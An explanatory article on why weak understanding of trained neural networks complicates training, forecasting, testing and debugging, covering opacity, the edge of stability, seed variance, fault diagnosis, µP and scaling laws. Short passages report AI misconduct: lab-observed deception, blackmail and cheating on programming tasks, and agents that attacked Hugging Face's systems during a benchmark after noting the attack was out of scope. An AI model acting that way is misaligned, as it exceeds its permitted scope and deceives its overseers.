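# Why weak understanding of how trained models behave underlies many development and testing problems in machine learning

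## What developers know about a trained model and what they do not

In machine learning, developers make software without writing out the rule it follows. They supply examples and a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and a training program changes the numbers until the function's outputs fit the examples. The finished function is a trained model. Some models recognise objects in photographs or flag fraudulent card payments. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write computer code and carry out long tasks on their own.

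Developers can read every number in a model they have built, but often cannot say why it gave a particular answer or what it will do with an untried input. Many researchers and company heads blame this weak understanding for much of the trouble developers have in training, forecasting, testing, debugging and repairing their systems. This diagnosis is older than today's language models. The researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a 2017 conference talk.

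### How a model is made

Most current models are neural networks. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes a network as a composition of many small functions called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function that acts as a threshold. The multipliers and constants are the model's weights. The developer chooses the architecture, which is the number of neurons, how they connect and which threshold function they use. The architecture defines a family of functions, one for every possible setting of the weights, and training picks one of them.

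Choosing a model's weights requires a measure of error, called the loss. For an input x with correct answer y, a common choice is the squared loss, (y − f(x))², where f(x) is the model's output. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss on the training data small. The usual method is gradient descent. The program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

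A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, is enough to show the training procedure. Suppose the only training example is x = 2 with the answer y = 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared-error loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 moves w to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and after more steps w settles near 3. Anyone can tell from this weight that the finished model triples its input.

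A large model can reach a low loss by memorising its training examples, so developers score it on a held-out test, which uses examples kept out of training. If the score is good, they usually accept the model; if not, they change settings such as the learning rate or the architecture and train again.

Language models go through the same loop at a much larger scale. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers have no idea how to choose good weights in advance, so they start with random ones, which may number in the billions or even trillions. The model then predicts the next word in a snippet of text, trillions of times, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely.

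That stage produces a model that can continue text but is not yet a dependable assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, further training that shapes how the model behaves. They can show it example answers to imitate, or they can let it act and score its outputs. This score, the reward signal, makes high-scoring outputs more likely in future. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, describes how OpenAI and its competitors do this. An evaluator, usually another AI, checks the model's actions against a written specification or "constitution", and the model earns reward for actions consistent with it. Developers also craft datasets meant to bring out good behaviour that the model can already draw from its original training text. Both methods adjust the model's weights rather than inserting the specification as a rule, and developers then have to find out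 how far the behaviour carries beyond the situations that training covered.

### Reading the weights and understanding the model

In ordinary code, a ten-line function can sort a list by taking the items one at a time and inserting each where it belongs among those already sorted. A programmer can argue from the code alone that this works. A single item is already in order. If the first k items are in order, the first k + 1 will be too, because the function inserts the new item after every item no larger than it and before every larger one. The argument covers every list, including lists that nobody will ever sort with the function.

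The code of an image classifier can be short too, but it only specifies that the computer should multiply, add, apply the threshold and pass the results on. The information that distinguishes cats from dogs is in the values of millions of weights, and a single weight may affect how the classifier labels thousands of different pictures. No one knows how to show from those values that the classifier will label the next photograph correctly, so someone has to test it on photographs and count how many it gets right.

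A developer can have complete access to a trained model and still not understand how it works. The developer can print every weight and record the activation, or output, of each internal component as the model handles a particular prompt. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but says that the numbers do not explain the model's behavior and are of little use for predicting its response to a new prompt. Researchers can also edit the numbers, but the results can be puzzling. Even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, they can sometimes alter its knowledge of that concept by editing a different place. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the situation to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

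Philosophers of science distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing why a finished model gives the outputs it gives, from learning opacity, which is not knowing why training produced that model. Stein and Raidl note that a network's designers have full access to the learning process and may still not understand it, so more access cannot solve the problem. They attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the process itself. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network abruptly begins to do well on held-out examples long after it has fitted its training examples. A developer can log every weight at every step of such a run and still not know why the change happened when it did.

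"Understanding" has no single accepted definition, and people use the word for at least three different abilities. The first is predicting what the model will do with a new input. The second is explaining the mechanism, which means identifying the internal parts that produced an output and what each of them computed. The third is explaining how training produced that mechanism, from which data, rewards and settings. Someone who understands the model that triples its input has all three abilities, but with a large model it is possible to have one without the others. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Dario Amodei, describes how researchers at Anthropic, the AI company Amodei heads, traced the way a language model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing "Dallas" triggers activity representing "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".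 This identifies a mechanism, but it does not explain why training produced a two-step route when a memorised answer would also have worked. It also gives only weak grounds for predicting how the model will handle the next question, since researchers have found models using different procedures for slight variations of one task.

### The diagnosis as a chain of claims

The diagnosis is hard to dispute or use when stated loosely, but it can be tested as five narrower claims about what happens when developers don't understand how a trained model behaves.

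1. **Training is trial and error.** Developers cannot derive good settings, so they try many and keep what scores well. A theory that reliably picked the settings before the run would count against this.
2. **Forecasts are weak.** Developers cannot say what a larger or differently trained model will be able to do. The check is to write the forecast down before training and compare.
3. **Tests only sample.** Without an argument that covers all inputs, a tester can only try some of them. If that matters in practice, models with equal scores should sometimes behave differently in use.
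4. **Causes are hard to locate.** Researchers can plant a known fault in a model and measure whether investigators find it, how long they need and which tools help.
5. **Fixes have side effects.** A developer can correct one behaviour and count how many others changed.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For instance, trial and error might yield regularities good enough to forecast from. Each claim also attributes a difficulty to weak understanding, and that attribution could be wrong. Testing may be hard because nobody has decided what the correct output is, in which case fully understanding the model's internals would not make it much easier. Evidence for the diagnosis has to link the difficulty to the lack of understanding, ideally by showing that the difficulty shrinks when understanding improves.

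### An early record from industry

In *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018), Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues at the Stockholm company Peltarion presented a case study of such difficulties in seven commercial projects, including property valuation for Swedish banks, card fraud detection and media recommendations. Some of the systems were prototypes, and others had been in production for more than ten years. The researchers took 12 challenges from existing research and drew on the experience of people who worked on the projects to record which challenges each project had clearly faced. Limited transparency was a clear challenge in five of the seven projects, troubleshooting in four and testing in all seven.

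In the oil project, a US exploration company had a network that estimated how much oil and gas a well at a given location would eventually yield. The engineers knew that the data were noisy and wanted to know why the network favoured one place over another. The developers could offer only a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much each geological input affects the output but could not account for patches where the data were poor. The engineers were highly reluctant to drill a hole costing more than $1 million without other evidence.

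In a weather-forecasting project, one component compressed weather data and reconstructed it, but the reconstructions came out badly blurred. The team ran several hundred experiments over two weeks before finding the cause, a pooling step that threw away resolution before the data was encoded. This case fits the diagnosis less well, because the faulty step was in the architecture, which the team had chosen itself and could read. The team lacked a way to trace the symptom to that step, and Arpteg and colleagues blame the lack of easy-to-use debugging tools. In the property project, developers lost several days to a data-shuffling setting that someone had switched by accident, a mistake any software team could make.

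Arpteg and colleagues marked all seven projects as having problems with testing, but the reasons they give mostly concern things other than opacity: small samples that miss rare cases, a world that keeps changing, randomness in training, and too few tools for testing data. They tie opacity more closely to planning. A team that doesn't understand how a model works has trouble seeing how to improve its results, and so cannot estimate how many attempts it will need. The owners of a project to detect poker-playing software cancelled it because it had no delivery date, although the developers thought it was going well. Because the study covers seven projects and has no comparison group of ordinary software, it can show that these problems occur together, but not how much of the trouble opacity caused.

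Arpteg and colleagues also doubted that the gap could close. They argue that nobody would need a network to solve a problem simple enough to put into symbolic logic, and that an accurate explanation of an irreducibly complex model will be just as complex as the model. This is a fair objection to explaining a whole model. It has less force against smaller questions, such as whether the estimate for one site rested on bad data, which is what the oil engineers needed to know.

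### Statements from the laboratories, 2025 and 2026

Amodei's April 2025 essay applies the same diagnosis to general-purpose language models. A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another or why it made a mistake. Amodei traces several practical problems to this. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. They find jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, only by stumbling on ones that work. Firms keep such models out of many high-stakes uses because they cannot set bounds on the models' errors. In mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations, a model's opacity can make it illegal to use.

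Amodei's essay argues from examples, and he has a stake in the remedy. Anthropic invests heavily in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts represent and compute, and Amodei writes that the company will try to gain a commercial advantage from it. He does set a checkable goal for Anthropic, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also concedes that people understand economies, snowflakes and the evolution of species in principle but not in detail. The gap is therefore not unique to AI, but he calls it unprecedented in a technology that people built themselves.

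In April 2025 Amodei wrote that no unexpected behaviour had yet become a major concern. In January 2026 his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* listed deception, blackmail and cheating on programming tasks, much of it seen in laboratory tests, and described training a model to follow instructions as "more an art than a science". The essay also argues for examining a model's internal mechanism, much as opening a watch that ticks normally can reveal a weak part that may soon make it fail. Knowledge of the mechanism could in principle show what the model would do in a situation that nobody can stage as a test.

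Leaders at other laboratories came to describe their work similarly. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that AI is "grown more than designed", that OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and that those results become harder to interpret as models become more capable. Pachocki's central admission is that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization, the way a model carries what it learned into new situations, and is unlikely to get one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. Pachocki concludes that checking by experiment whether a training method worked is, for now, arguably more important than the method itself. This is close to the third claim in the chain.

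Other remarks from the same week are less relevant to this diagnosis than they seem. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", but he was referring to the effects of very capable AI, not to what goes on inside a model. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, as writing that auditing models for unwanted behaviour was starting to get really hard and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. Its account of a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems while working on a coding benchmark, shows another way in which people can have access to more information than they can understand. Investigators had the agents' written reasoning, in which one agent noted that the attack was out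 of scope before carrying on. But there was so much material that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were themselves often unreliable.

None of this had stopped development. OpenAI paused some training after the incident, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, with AI agents doing about three days of work for every human working day. Running many experiments can substitute for theory when the aim is a better score, but it works less well when the aim is to rule something out, such as people losing control of a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Amodei writes that this risk depends partly on how well developers can see inside the model, but also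 on how carefully they train it and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

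## Why training runs are hard to control

Before a training run starts, a developer has to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training will not adjust. These include the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples go into each update), the probability distribution that supplies the starting weights, and the width and depth of the network. Developers calculate few of these settings. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of training to emerge, but they write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that developers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error. Trial and error is tolerable when a run takes ten minutes, but much less so when a run takes weeks on thousands of chips and the developer can afford only one.

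### Three properties of training

Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that network training shares with complex natural systems: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to outside conditions, which for a network means its training data.

A formula from population biology shows how strong sensitivity to the starting point can be. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. Stein and Raidl make a milder claim about networks. They think the exact starting weights matter less than the distribution a developer draws them from. They cite experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in which changing only the parameters of that distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. Kaiming He and colleagues found a network that learned from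 one distribution of starting weights but not from another that differed in a single parameter. One cause of such failures is saturation, in which a neuron's input lands where its threshold function is almost flat. The slope of the loss is then close to zero, so gradient descent hardly changes the weights involved.

Training involves feedback because each weight's step depends on the slope of the loss, which depends on all the other weights, and those have just moved too. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why nobody can solve the equations for a realistic network in advance. Researchers have to run the training and watch, so they face the problems of any experimental science, such as experiments that favour the result the researcher hopes for and statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold.

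Small changes to the training data can change a model's behaviour. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image in a way that no viewer could see, and retraining on the altered set flipped the model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples also matters. In a 2009 experiment on recognising shapes, how well the network generalised depended on whether, and for how long, it trained on regular shapes such as squares and circles before moving to more varied ones.

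Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because the three properties are part of the learning process and removing them would change how networks learn. They write that research on reducing opacity, except by building interpretable algorithms from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

The argument supports only a narrower conclusion. The one-weight model that learns to triple its input has feedback at every step, yet each step multiplies its distance from the right answer by 0.6. After t steps the weight is 3 − 2(0.6)ᵗ, so anyone can calculate its value at step 1,000 without running the first 999. Feedback alone therefore does not prevent a solution. Feedback among millions of weights in a nonlinear system may well prevent one for the individual weights, but a developer rarely needs to know those. Stein and Raidl note that biologists can describe how populations of predators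 and prey rise and fall without following each animal, and they call the search for a similarly coarse description of training a promising route. The choice of starting weights also has some basis in theory. Simon and colleagues note that one standard rule, which shrinks the starting weights in proportion to the square root of the layer's width, follows from the central limit theorem.

Researchers still need to find averages that are both predictable and useful to a developer. Curvature, which limits how large a step gradient descent can take, is one of the best-studied candidates.

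### The edge of stability

The curve L = ax²/2 has its minimum at x = 0 and has curvature a. Its slope at x is ax, so each step with learning rate η moves x to x − ηax, which multiplies x by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1 and each step moves x further from the minimum.

With η = 0.1, the limit on a is 20. If a = 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x crosses the minimum every time but lands closer to it, and after 50 steps it is at about 0.5% of its original distance. If a = 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

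The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction. The sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). By the reasoning above, training should work only while the sharpness stays below 2/η.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks during training. In one experiment, they used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and computed every step from all the images at once. The learning rate was 0.01, which puts the limit for stable sharpness at 200. The sharpness rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a simple quadratic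 curve, the swings would have kept growing and training would have diverged. In the network, the loss continued to fall, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit. The researchers saw the same pattern across many architectures and tasks and named it the edge of stability.

Lowering the learning rate does not solve the problem. When Cohen and colleagues trained a larger image network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Keeping this network below the limit throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009, which they judge too slow to be reasonable. In another test, they cut the learning rate partway through a run, and the sharpness, which had been level, immediately began to rise towards the new limit. So a developer can't measure the sharpness once and calculate a safe learning rate from it, because the sharpness that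 training reaches depends on the learning rate.

### What researchers have explained since

The simple curve leaves out how curvature changes as the weights move. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) showed that this change keeps training from diverging. For example, let the loss be sx²/2, where s is the curvature in the x direction and gradient descent adjusts both x and s. The slope with respect to s is x²/2, which is positive on both sides of the minimum, so every step lowers s as x swings back and forth, and wider swings lower it more. If x starts at 1 and s at 21, with a learning rate η of 0.1, the swings grow from 1 to about 1.8, but by the tenth step s has dropped below 2/η = 20, after which the swings shrink. In a real network, this effect comes from the third-order term in the expansion of the loss, which the usual quadratic analysis drops. It works against the network's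 tendency to sharpen, and the balance between the two holds the sharpness near 2/η.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) uses this mechanism to derive an equation, called the central flow, that predicts the path the weights follow once the swings are averaged out. Its solutions closely matched the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures. For plain gradient descent, the loss along this averaged path falls steadily even when the measured loss goes up and down. The method is an example of the coarse description that Stein and Raidl hoped for, though so far it covers only training in which every step uses the whole data set. It also assumes the tendency to sharpen, which nobody has explained for realistic networks.

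Lee and Lee (2026, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*) narrowed down the source of the sharpening. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with learning rates spanning seven orders of magnitude and a range of optimizers, the procedures that turn slopes into weight updates. Many optimizers use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. A common form of momentum, set to 0.9, multiplies the effective learning rate by ten. Once Lee and Lee corrected for this, the sharpness curves of the different optimizers almost coincided until training came near the edge. Sharpness fell at low rates and rose at middle rates, and the choice of optimizer determined where it stopped rising only at high rates. The shape of the curve before the edge differed between architectures. These results suggest that the network and its task produce the sharpening, and that sharpening does not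 always happen, although earlier work had often presumed that it did.

When developers compute each step from a small random batch of examples, as they normally do, the sharpness of the whole loss settles below 2/η. Batch sharpness, the average curvature of a single batch's loss along that batch's own slope, reaches 2/η instead. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits this finding to Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano and proposes a mechanism for the gap between the sharpness of the whole loss and 2/η.

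Until recently it was unclear whether any of this holds for language models, because measuring curvature in a large network takes a lot of computation. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 saved checkpoints from over 100 language-model training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at several learning rates. They corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because the approximation diverges along those at any learning rate. At many checkpoints the corrected simulation was stable at the learning rate in use and diverged at a slightly higher one, so the run was at the edge. Runs were not at the edge when the batch was small or after the developer had lowered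 the learning rate far enough, as developers usually do towards the end of a run. When the learning rate was about ten times the estimated limit, real training still finished, but with a worse loss.

Developers can therefore measure how close a run is to instability, at least in models much smaller than the largest commercial ones. They still can't predict which learning rate will give the best model. Simon and colleagues list among the field's open problems how curvature is linked to what a network finally learns.

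### Repeating a run with a different seed

A random seed is a number that sets a program's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If two runs differ only in their seed, any difference between their scores is noise. A developer needs to know how large this noise is before concluding that a new setting improved the score.

The noise looks fairly small in the initial training of language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most runs trained in much the same way, but a few were outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar check on a model with 3 billion weights. The main benefit of the method under test was similar in direction and size across three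 seeds, though one secondary measure improved in only two of them.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model with 1.6 billion weights, already 90% of the way through training, was finished three times, each time on different data. The average scores over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but scores on single tests varied more. On one test of common-sense questions they ranged from 63.1 to 64.8, so a developer watching only that test could have mistaken noise for progress. Because the three runs shared the first 90% of their training, the experiment probably understates how much fully separate runs would differ.

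Later training on smaller data sets can be much noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first compared training recipes using single runs, then repeated one recipe, changing only the seed. The test had 1,000 questions, which implies a sampling error of about ±3.4 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The paper acknowledges that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve. An average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two seeds both produce 60% accuracy but only 20% of the predictions overlap.

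Some of the variation in published scores comes from testing rather than training. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same finished model can score differently each time someone tests it. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), scores on a 30-question mathematics exam varied by up to 15% across 20 tests of each of nine models. On an exam that short, one extra correct answer adds more than three percentage points. Testing the model several times is an easy way to deal with this noise. Noise from training is harder to deal with because each repeat means training another model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats repeated runs as too expensive at large scale and proposes instead measuring how much the score moves between the last few checkpoints of a single run.

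Hardware can make runs differ even when the seed is the same. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In arithmetic with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer adds from left to right, rounding at each step, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Chips that split a sum among many processors may not always add in the same order, and training can amplify the tiny difference. Stein and Raidl accept that such effects play a role. The seed experiments above do not measure how much of the variation comes from hardware.

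Two training runs that start from different random seeds end with different weights, but in the initial training of language models, their average scores are usually close. Much of the sensitivity to the starting point that matters to a developer seems to appear in outlier runs, in later training and in individual answers.

### Faults that do not stop the program

A mistake in ordinary code often causes a crash or an obviously wrong result. A mistake in training code may cause neither, because gradient descent will still lower the loss as far as the faulty setup allows. The loss curve has only one number per step, and very different faults can produce similar curves. If the loss falls for a while and then levels off too high, the learning rate may be too low to make progress, or so high that the weights keep bouncing across the minimum. The same curve could also come from saturated neurons,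 labels attached to the wrong examples, or a layer that throws information away, like the pooling step that delayed Peltarion's weather team by two weeks.

Several research groups have built tools that try to identify the fault from these numbers and others, such as the size of the gradients. To test how well this works, Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, planted known faults in 38 programs from the programming site Stack Overflow and recorded 5,542 training runs. A simple classifier then used the first five passes through the data to predict whether each run's fault was in the network's layers, hyperparameters, loss function or optimizer. Guessing would score 0.25.

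The classifier scored 0.469 when it had been trained on other runs of the same program, but only 0.279 on programs it had not been trained on, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Jahan found that it had largely learned to recognise the programs. The same measurements could be used to predict which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time, compared with less than 3% by chance. When Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, so that they no longer matched the faults, a six-fault version of the classifier still scored 0.41, compared with 0.47 on the true labels.

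Older tools had the same weakness. Jahan retested DeepFD, from 2022, and DEFault, a 2025 tool Jahan had helped create. Both scored above 0.65 on familiar programs and about 0.32 on new ones. Two rule-based tools raised warnings on 94% and 100% of the runs, so their warnings did not help distinguish one fault from another.

Predicting whether a run's loss will explode is easier. Of the 219 runs in which this happened, 96% exploded during the first pass through the data. Adding curvature measurements raised the detection score on unfamiliar programs from 0.918 to 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Jahan also tried a simple rule that stops any run with extreme curvature at the start. It never stopped a healthy run. It stopped 121 of 179 unstable runs on the programs used to set the rule, but only 10 when Jahan held out each program in turn.

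Recording more data about a training run did not always lead to a better understanding of it. Jahan added measurements of the optimizer and of the neurons' activity to help a classifier detect a different problem, a wide gap between accuracy on the training data and on held-out data. The classifier's detection score on new programs fell from 0.858 to 0.612, because the additional measurements mostly helped it recognise programs it had been trained on.

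These were small programs with artificial faults, and 38 programs may be too few for a classifier to learn what faults have in common. The results are weak evidence of how an experienced engineer would do on a large language model. Still, they suggest that engineers lack a way to predict the curve that a correct version of the program would produce, so that they could compare the faulty curve with it.

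### The case for a theory of training

Simon and colleagues start from many of the same facts as Stein and Raidl but are much more hopeful. They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, because developers have far better access to a training run than a meteorologist has to the weather.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Stein and Raidl use "opacity" for a lack of understanding, whatever its cause, and they too blame complexity. The two papers differ more on how much a theory has to cover. Simon and colleagues want one that predicts averages, and they compare it to the physics of fluids. An engineer can't calculate the path of turbulent water through a pipe, but can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from the Reynolds number, which depends on the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. Simon and colleagues see the edge of stability as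 a similar regularity, as they do the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computation.

They also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the most interesting networks are recent and easy to experiment on, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Another is that language models are too complicated. They reply that theories of small parts of the system are already useful. They say it remains fundamentally unclear why Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, beats plain gradient descent on them. They list ten such open directions and expect a theory to be able to resolve them within the next decade.

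That timetable is a forecast by people who work on the theory, and the evidence for it is uneven so far. The evidence is strongest where a theory has produced checkable numbers, as the central flow did. Even a successful theory of averages could leave much of learning opacity in place. A developer might be able to use it to choose a learning rate without learning why training produced one internal mechanism and not another. Simon and colleagues accept that their approach is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and look to interpretability for those answers.

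### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

This kind of theory has had its clearest practical success with network width, the number of neurons in each layer. With the usual settings, the best learning rate gets smaller as the network gets wider, so a developer who tunes it on a narrow model to save compute will choose a rate that is too high for the wide model.

A neuron with n inputs multiplies each one by its own weight and adds up the results. If the inputs are each about 1 in size and the weights are random, as they are at the start of training, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of n. Developers therefore make the starting weights about 1/√n in size, which keeps the sum around 1. The weights are around 0.1 with 100 inputs and around 0.01 with 10,000.

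Training updates tend to add up rather than cancel, because gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that pushes the output the desired way. Adam moves every weight by an amount close to the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, a step changes the output of the neuron with 100 inputs by about 0.1 and the output of the one with 10,000 inputs by about 10, which is enough to ruin the run. Dividing the learning rate by 100 for the wider layer brings the change back to 0.1.

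The Maximal Update Parameterization, or µP, applies this reasoning to the whole network. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote each learning rate as a base value times a power of the width, η = η₀ × widthᶜ, and worked out which powers keep training working as the width grows without limit. For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, c is −1, as in the example. Other layers follow different rules. The output layer's initial weights, for instance, have to be smaller, scaled by 1/width instead of the usual 1/√width, so the rest of the network has to change more to produce an answer.

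Simon and colleagues explain that, in very wide networks, every choice of powers that keeps training from blowing up or stalling leads to one of two outcomes. In one, the network's internal activity stays almost constant during training and only the output changes. In the other, which µP is designed to produce, the internal activity adapts to the data. Most tasks need this adaptation, so the theory determines which powers to use.

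A developer using µP builds a narrow version of the planned model, trains it many times with different values of η₀, and keeps the best value. The developer then uses the same η₀ for the full model, and the formulas adjust each layer's learning rate. If the hidden layers are 32 times as wide, their learning rate is divided by 32. Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, at a range of widths. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual settings, but the best base rate stayed nearly the same under µP.

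The method's theory describes networks of unlimited width, so it may not apply exactly to real ones. The transfer works only if the best learning rate stabilizes at widths small enough for developers to test, and Simon and colleagues say that the theory does not fully explain how well this works in practice. Later research suggests that the best rate depends largely on a few statistics that stabilize quickly as width grows. Researchers have since worked out similar rules for depth, but other ways of enlarging a model still need their own. Changing the batch size also requires a separate adjustment. With plain gradient descent on batches, doubling the batch size roughly doubles the suitable learning rate, while for Adam-like optimizers the rate should, in theory, grow with the square root of the batch size.

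µP therefore counts partly against the claim that training is trial and error, since a formula now replaces a search that developers would otherwise have to repeat on the large model. It also supports the broader diagnosis, because a practical difficulty shrank once researchers understood its cause. Developers still have to find η₀ by trying values, but they can do it on a model small enough to train many times.

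## Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

µP can tell a developer which learning rate to give a large model, but not how good that model will be. To estimate that before paying for the run, developers use scaling laws. They train a range of small models, fit a curve to the final losses and read off the value for the model they plan to build. This often works well for the loss. It is much less reliable for what most people want to know, which is what the model will be able to do.

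### Extrapolating the loss

A common scaling law for language models is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average loss per token (a word or piece of a word) on held-out text. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because no model can predict every next word of a text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. A and B set their size, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

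In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the constants from more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536, or 2.58. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 4,900 times as much computation, it gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the data another ten times larger would lower the predicted loss by only about 0.12.

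Nobody derived these five constants from a theory. Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with regularities such as Kepler's laws, and list predicting scaling laws as an open problem in the field. Kepler's laws gave good forecasts for decades before Newton explained them, so a fitted curve can be useful even when nobody can explain it.

The fairest way to test a forecast is to write it down before the training run ends. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a test. OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from part of a standard programming test. On another task, which asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed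 that trend.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Suppose a task has an answer ten tokens long and the model must get every token right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰. That is about 11% when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99. When p is 0.5, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably get every question wrong on a test with a few hundred questions. A steady rise in p can therefore look like a new skill appearing suddenly.

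In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if large models have it and small models lack it, so that nobody could have forecast it by extrapolating from the small models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. When they scored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, instead of accepting only a perfect answer, the jumps became smooth curves.

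The metric explanation is correct for many published curves, but it does not solve the forecasting problem. Someone who asks for a sum or a working program needs the whole answer to be right, so the jump in exact answers matters even if a more lenient measure rises smoothly. A developer could forecast the jump by extrapolating p and raising it to the tenth power, but few real tasks have a known number of steps with independent errors, and a model may correct an earlier mistake.

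The explanation also assumes that p rises smoothly. A smooth average loss does not guarantee this, because the average covers many kinds of text. Suppose one token in every thousand depends on a particular skill. If the model abruptly acquired that skill and the loss on those tokens dropped from 3 to 0.1, the average loss would fall by only 0.0029, too little to notice on a plot of the training run.

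A model's score on a multiple-choice test can fall even as the probability it gives the right answer rises. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong answer 0.25. A larger model might give them 0.35 and 0.40, and so pick the wrong answer even though it gives the right one a higher probability than the small model did. To forecast the score, a developer has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

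Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found some improvements to be "stubbornly emergent". What changed inside the model in these cases is still unknown.

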